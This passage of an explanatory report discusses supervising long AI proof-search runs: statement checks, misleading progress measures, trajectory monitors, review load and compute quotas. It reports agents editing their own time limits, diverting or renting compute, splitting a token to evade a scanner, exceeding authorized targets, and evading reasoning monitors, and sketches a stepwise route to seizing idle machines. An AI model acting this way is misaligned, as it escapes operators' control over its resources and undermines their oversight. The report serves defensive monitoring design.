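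| AI Scientist, time limit | Machine-learning experiments | Time | Yes, it tried to double its time | Yes |
| ROME | Agent tasks during training | Possibly money | No, it diverted chips it already had | No |
| Hugging Face incident | Hacking exercises | A score, through information | Yes, a rented sandbox | Indirectly, for internet access |
| FunSearch | Mathematical constructions | A score | No | Not applicable |

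None of these cases meets all four conditions. The AI Scientist comes closest, because it tried to get more time for its own task, but that task was machine-learning experiments rather than proof search. Its edit to the time limit had nothing to do with the subject of the experiment, so a prover whose time limit is in a file it can change would have the same opportunity.

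## How people monitor runs that last for days

A proof can pass every check in Lean even if the run that produced it broke its limits. An operator therefore has to monitor separately whether the result is right, whether the run is making progress, and whether the system's conduct is acceptable.

Lean mostly settles whether the result is correct. According to Hindustan Times, a machine check is for now as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for the 17-million-line Riemann proof. Lean also helps people measure progress, because a lemma stays proved once the kernel has accepted it, but it provides almost no information about how the system behaves during a run.

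The files of the Fermat proof contain one trace of how the agents used compute. About 11,700 of the 60,474 files set their own heartbeat limits, and some remove the limit. Mathlib has five such lines. Overriding the limit is a breach only if the operator has forbidden it. The files don't show which machines ran the search or who approved them, and Anthropic published the code without the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

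### Checking the statement before the run

A prover can spend days on a statement that isn't the one people care about, so somebody should check the statement before the run starts. In November 2025, for example, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on Erdős problem 124, which had been open for almost 30 years. Aristotle produced a proof in Lean within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users, asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, replied that an expert should first confirm the statement and that someone should check whether the literature already contained a solution.

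The problem is about which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of a few given numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Take a list of whole numbers in increasing order that starts with 1. If no number in it exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins

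1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

because 1 is the zeroth power of all three. The powers of d that are smaller than a later entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The entries before x therefore add up to at least

(x − 1) × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1,

and the criterion applies. If 1 didn't count as a power, the list would start with 3 and this argument would fail.

Thomas Bloom confirmed in the discussion that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question, but Erdős had asked it in two versions. Aristotle proved the easier one, which is in two obscure problem collections from 1997. The harder one is in a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors. Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easier version, which he himself had only copied onto his website.

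Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully represented the conjecture on the website, or something slightly stronger, so comparing the two would not have revealed the difficulty. Someone had to compare the Lean statement with the 1996 paper. That takes an expert a few hours at most, which is little time compared with a run of several days. A surprisingly quick proof is another good reason to reread the statement.

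A long run also generates thousands of statements. In the Fermat run, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, and Claude agents wrote the rest. Before any agent worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. On Day 11, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample. Lean would have kept a false lemma out of the final proof, but the provers could have wasted days trying to prove it.

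### Signs of progress and how they mislead

The Fermat agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. The platform keeps all of a project's statements in one tree, linked by Lean proofs, so a supervisor can see which subgoals are still open.

The number of closed subgoals is the most obvious measure of progress. In the Fermat run it was about 2,100 on Day 2, more than 10,000 on Day 6 and 29,511 at the end. On Day 6, about halfway through the run, the agents had proved roughly a third of the theorems, but nobody could calculate that fraction then because the agents were still adding statements to the tree. The count even fell on Day 7, when a change in the dependencies left some proved theorems outside the tree.

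The number of open subgoals is just as hard to interpret. When a prover splits a hard lemma into four easier ones, it has made progress, but the count rises from one to four. A single open lemma may contain the whole difficulty of the theorem. Two of the deepest parts of the Fermat proof stayed open until 10 p.m. on Day 11. Then an agent proved one last statement, and within seconds the platform marked both parts and the final theorem as proved.

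Claude's estimates of how long the remaining work would take were wrong in both directions. In their shared plan on the morning of Day 5, the agents estimated that the rest of an argument due to the mathematician Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Another step, which an agent had expected to take weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but a second agent noticed that it depended on a theorem estimated to take months.

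A supervisor can instead count verified lemmas or lines of Lean, which are certain to be correct but may not be new. In Claude's own assessment of the finished Fermat proof, about two in five theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

Even a "proved" label needs checking, because Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the statements below it in the tree. If lemma A cited lemma B and B cited A, each proof would be valid given the other lemma, but neither lemma would be proved. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the team that it was still waiting for an independent recheck. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform, and the day after that they built the whole tree as one Lean project.

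Comparing a run's spending with its budget shows when it will have to stop, but not how close it is to a proof. Under the simple success curve, a run that has used 90% of its budget without success is no closer than it was at the start. Spending is more useful for monitoring conduct, because a run that uses more than its operator granted has either acquired extra compute or been billed wrongly.

### A month-long project by a non-expert

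Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, describes what supervision is like for someone who can't judge the mathematics. Dan Abramov, a programmer and self-described "math noob", spent a month of his free time getting AI models to prove a conjecture by the mathematician John Conway. It concerns the omnific integers, the whole numbers of a system that also contains infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Conway conjectured that if ab = cd, there are e, f, g and h with

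a = ef, b = gh, c = eg, d = fh.

This always works for positive whole numbers. For example, 6 × 20 = 8 × 15 gives e = 2, f = 3, g = 4 and h = 5.

Claude picked the problem. Before starting, Abramov asked it whether the conjecture had a reasonably short statement in Lean, because otherwise he would have had no way to persuade anyone to look at a proof. At first he simply told the AI to solve the problem, and those attempts failed badly. The proof he eventually obtained passed a public registry's mechanical checks, and a few people who know both Lean and the field told him that the statement seems correct. Mathematicians have not independently verified the proof, and Abramov invites them to refute it.

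Abramov's project is evidence that a non-expert can supervise the result, at least well enough to give experts something short to check. Supervising the agent's conduct requires clear limits but no mathematical knowledge. In one of his first prompts, Abramov told the model "don't hesitate to burn all my tokens on this". This clearly allows an agent to use everything he has paid for. It is less clear whether it also covers a second subscription or a rented server, and it would be hard to blame an agent that thought it did. An operator can avoid the ambiguity by stating an amount and requiring permission for anything more.

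### From single actions to whole trajectories

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden commands and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded from its long-horizon model that this isn't enough for runs of hours, days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. For example, the model split a login token in two and rejoined the pieces only when the program ran, to get past the security scanner.

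A prover could acquire a machine in the same piecemeal way:

1. It lists the machines that its login can reach.
2. It copies the Lean project to an idle one.
3. It installs Lean there.
4. It starts a search.

Programmers do all of these things every day, so a check on single commands would probably pass each of them. Trajectory monitoring covers the whole sequence, which makes it much easier to see that the run now has a second machine.

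OpenAI made four changes before it gave staff access to the model again. It built new tests from the incidents it had observed, and it reports that better results on these tests correlated with safer behaviour in actual use. It trained the model to remember instructions, after finding that its models got worse at this over long runs. It added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the monitor's interventions.

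The training helps when an instruction is still in the context but the model no longer acts on it. It can't restore a condition that a summary has left out, so the scaffold has to repeat the operator's limits in every session, as it does the main goal.

People need to be able to inspect the session because a system's own account of its work is selective. Claude chose most of the excerpts in Anthropic's Fermat timeline. They include several of its mistakes and are informative about the mathematics, but someone reviewing the system's conduct needs the full log, or at least a sample that it didn't choose.

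The improvement that OpenAI found when it replayed the earlier incidents is encouraging, but the test was weak:

- The set was small, and OpenAI published no rates. Its claim that the safeguards caught considerably more could mean a rise from three in ten to six in ten, or to nine in ten.
- The situations came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they are a poor guide to new ones.
- The model's behaviour is partly random, so it didn't necessarily misbehave again in a replay.
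- OpenAI itself judged how serious the missed incidents were.

The severity ratings matter especially for compute acquisition, because OpenAI rated the model's logins to other machines as low-severity. That rating may be fair, since the model did no reported damage, but a monitor that uses the same scale could let a prover take over an idle machine without alerting anyone.

OpenAI has also published results from a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers can train against a failure once they know about it, so the improvement is evidence about that kind of situation but weaker evidence about situations that nobody has turned into a test.

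### Faster alerts and less readable reasoning

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and largest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider monitoring that followed the Hugging Face incident. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The system pages staff about any likely breach of a critical boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

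If both steps take the full time, about an hour passes between the first suspicion and the pause. A prover could start a job on another machine within minutes, so the system wouldn't prevent that. But if the detectors notice the job, the system would limit the gain to about an hour of extra search.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, though this varies a lot. Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an early version of Astra solved ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science for less than $2,000 of tokens each. At 20%, monitoring would add less than $400 to the cost of each solution. Any failed attempts would raise that figure, because they need monitoring just as much.

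If the money for monitoring has to come out of a fixed budget, less is left for the search. A prover with 72 hours' worth of compute would get

72 / 1.2 = 60 hours

of searching. With the τ of 100 hours from the earlier examples, its chance of finding a proof would fall from 51% to 45%.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. The company relies mainly on alignment, with monitoring as an extra layer, and acknowledges a need for audits that look beyond the written reasoning.

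In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would reduce the number of flags, but a model that is harder to monitor would also receive somewhat fewer, so the flags alone can't show how much Astra's behaviour improved.

Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried more about Astra's design than about Astra itself. Astra is a looped Transformer, which can pass its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. The experts feared that other companies would adopt and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

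Less readable reasoning is a smaller problem for detecting compute acquisition than for detecting behavior such as deliberately performing badly. To use another machine, a prover has to log in and start a job, and both actions leave records outside the model. The reasoning is mainly useful for working out why the prover used the machine and whether it knew about the limit.

### How much there is to review

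Anthropic's zeta-function run, with its 60 subagents, gives an idea of the workload. If all of them are active, every hour on the clock produces 60 hours of log. Over a full day that is

60 × 24 = 1,440 hours of log,

and a person who works eight hours a day would face 180 hours of log for every hour of work. The text alone is too much to read. The run's 31 million output tokens are roughly 23 million words, which would take about 1,550 hours at 250 words a minute.

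Monitoring is much easier if people read only the actions. The subagents ran 2,400 shell commands, or about one every 54 seconds, so a few people working in shifts could read them all. But many of the commands start a script, and the reader would have to open the script to see what it does.

In practice an automated monitor does the first reading and people look at its alarms. Suppose it examines each hour of log and raises a false alarm in 1% of them. That makes

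1,440 × 0.01 ≈ 14 false alarms a day.

Reviewing about 14 false alarms a day, at 15 minutes each, takes someone about three and a half hours. If one hour of log in 10,000 contains a real violation and the monitor catches 90% of these, it will find one about every eight days and raise over 100 false alarms in that time. A reviewer who has dismissed that many is likely to dismiss the next alarm too quickly. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

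Pauses also take up working time. If each false alarm stopped the whole run for 30 minutes, the run would lose about seven hours a day. If it stopped only the subagent concerned, the loss would be seven of the day's 1,440 agent-hours, or half of one percent. But pausing one subagent isn't enough when the subagents can message each other and carry on each other's work, as the Hugging Face agents did.

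In OpenAI's first design, the user decided whether an alarm was false. But a user who wants a proof has a reason to let the run continue, especially if the alarm is about extra compute that would help find the proof. Whoever owns the machines should judge alarms about extra compute.

### Measures aimed at compute

Operators can also control compute directly, without having to interpret the agent's behaviour. These measures are ordinary practice in computing departments, and none of them depends on reading the model's reasoning:

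| Measure | How it works | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quota | A program that the agent can't reach stops the run at its limit | Some runs stop shortly before they would have found a proof | Machines outside the quota |
| Separate billing | Each run has its own account and logins, so its charges stand out | Work to set up each account and read the bills | Compute that someone else pays for, and anything spent before the bill arrives |
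| Approval for new machines | A person confirms each machine before it starts | Waiting, above all at night | Machines that are already running |
| Request channel | The agent can ask a person for more time or compute | Someone has to answer | An agent that doesn't ask, or ignores a refusal |

A hard quota can stop runs that would have found a proof with more time. With a τ of 100 hours, about half of all 72-hour runs reach the limit without a proof, and 21% of those would have found one with another day. An operator can recover much of this loss by saving the lemma pool and notes when the quota stops a run, then deciding whether to pay for a second run.

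Approval is cheaper than it looks, because the prover can keep searching while it waits. In the earlier example, a prover that got its second machine after an hour had a 76% chance of a proof within 72 hours. If the request arrives in the evening and nobody reads it for 12 hours, the prover gets

12 + 2 × 60 = 132 hours' worth of searching,

and its chance is still 73%. A whole night's delay costs it about three percentage points.

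The main drawback of a request channel is the time it takes to answer requests. If each of 60 subagents sent two requests a day, someone would have to handle 120 messages daily, so it makes sense for subagents to send requests to the coordinator, which can combine them into one. The prompt has to state that the channel exists and what the agent may request. The scaffold should save every answer in persistent memory, because a later session without a record of a refusal may treat the question as still open.
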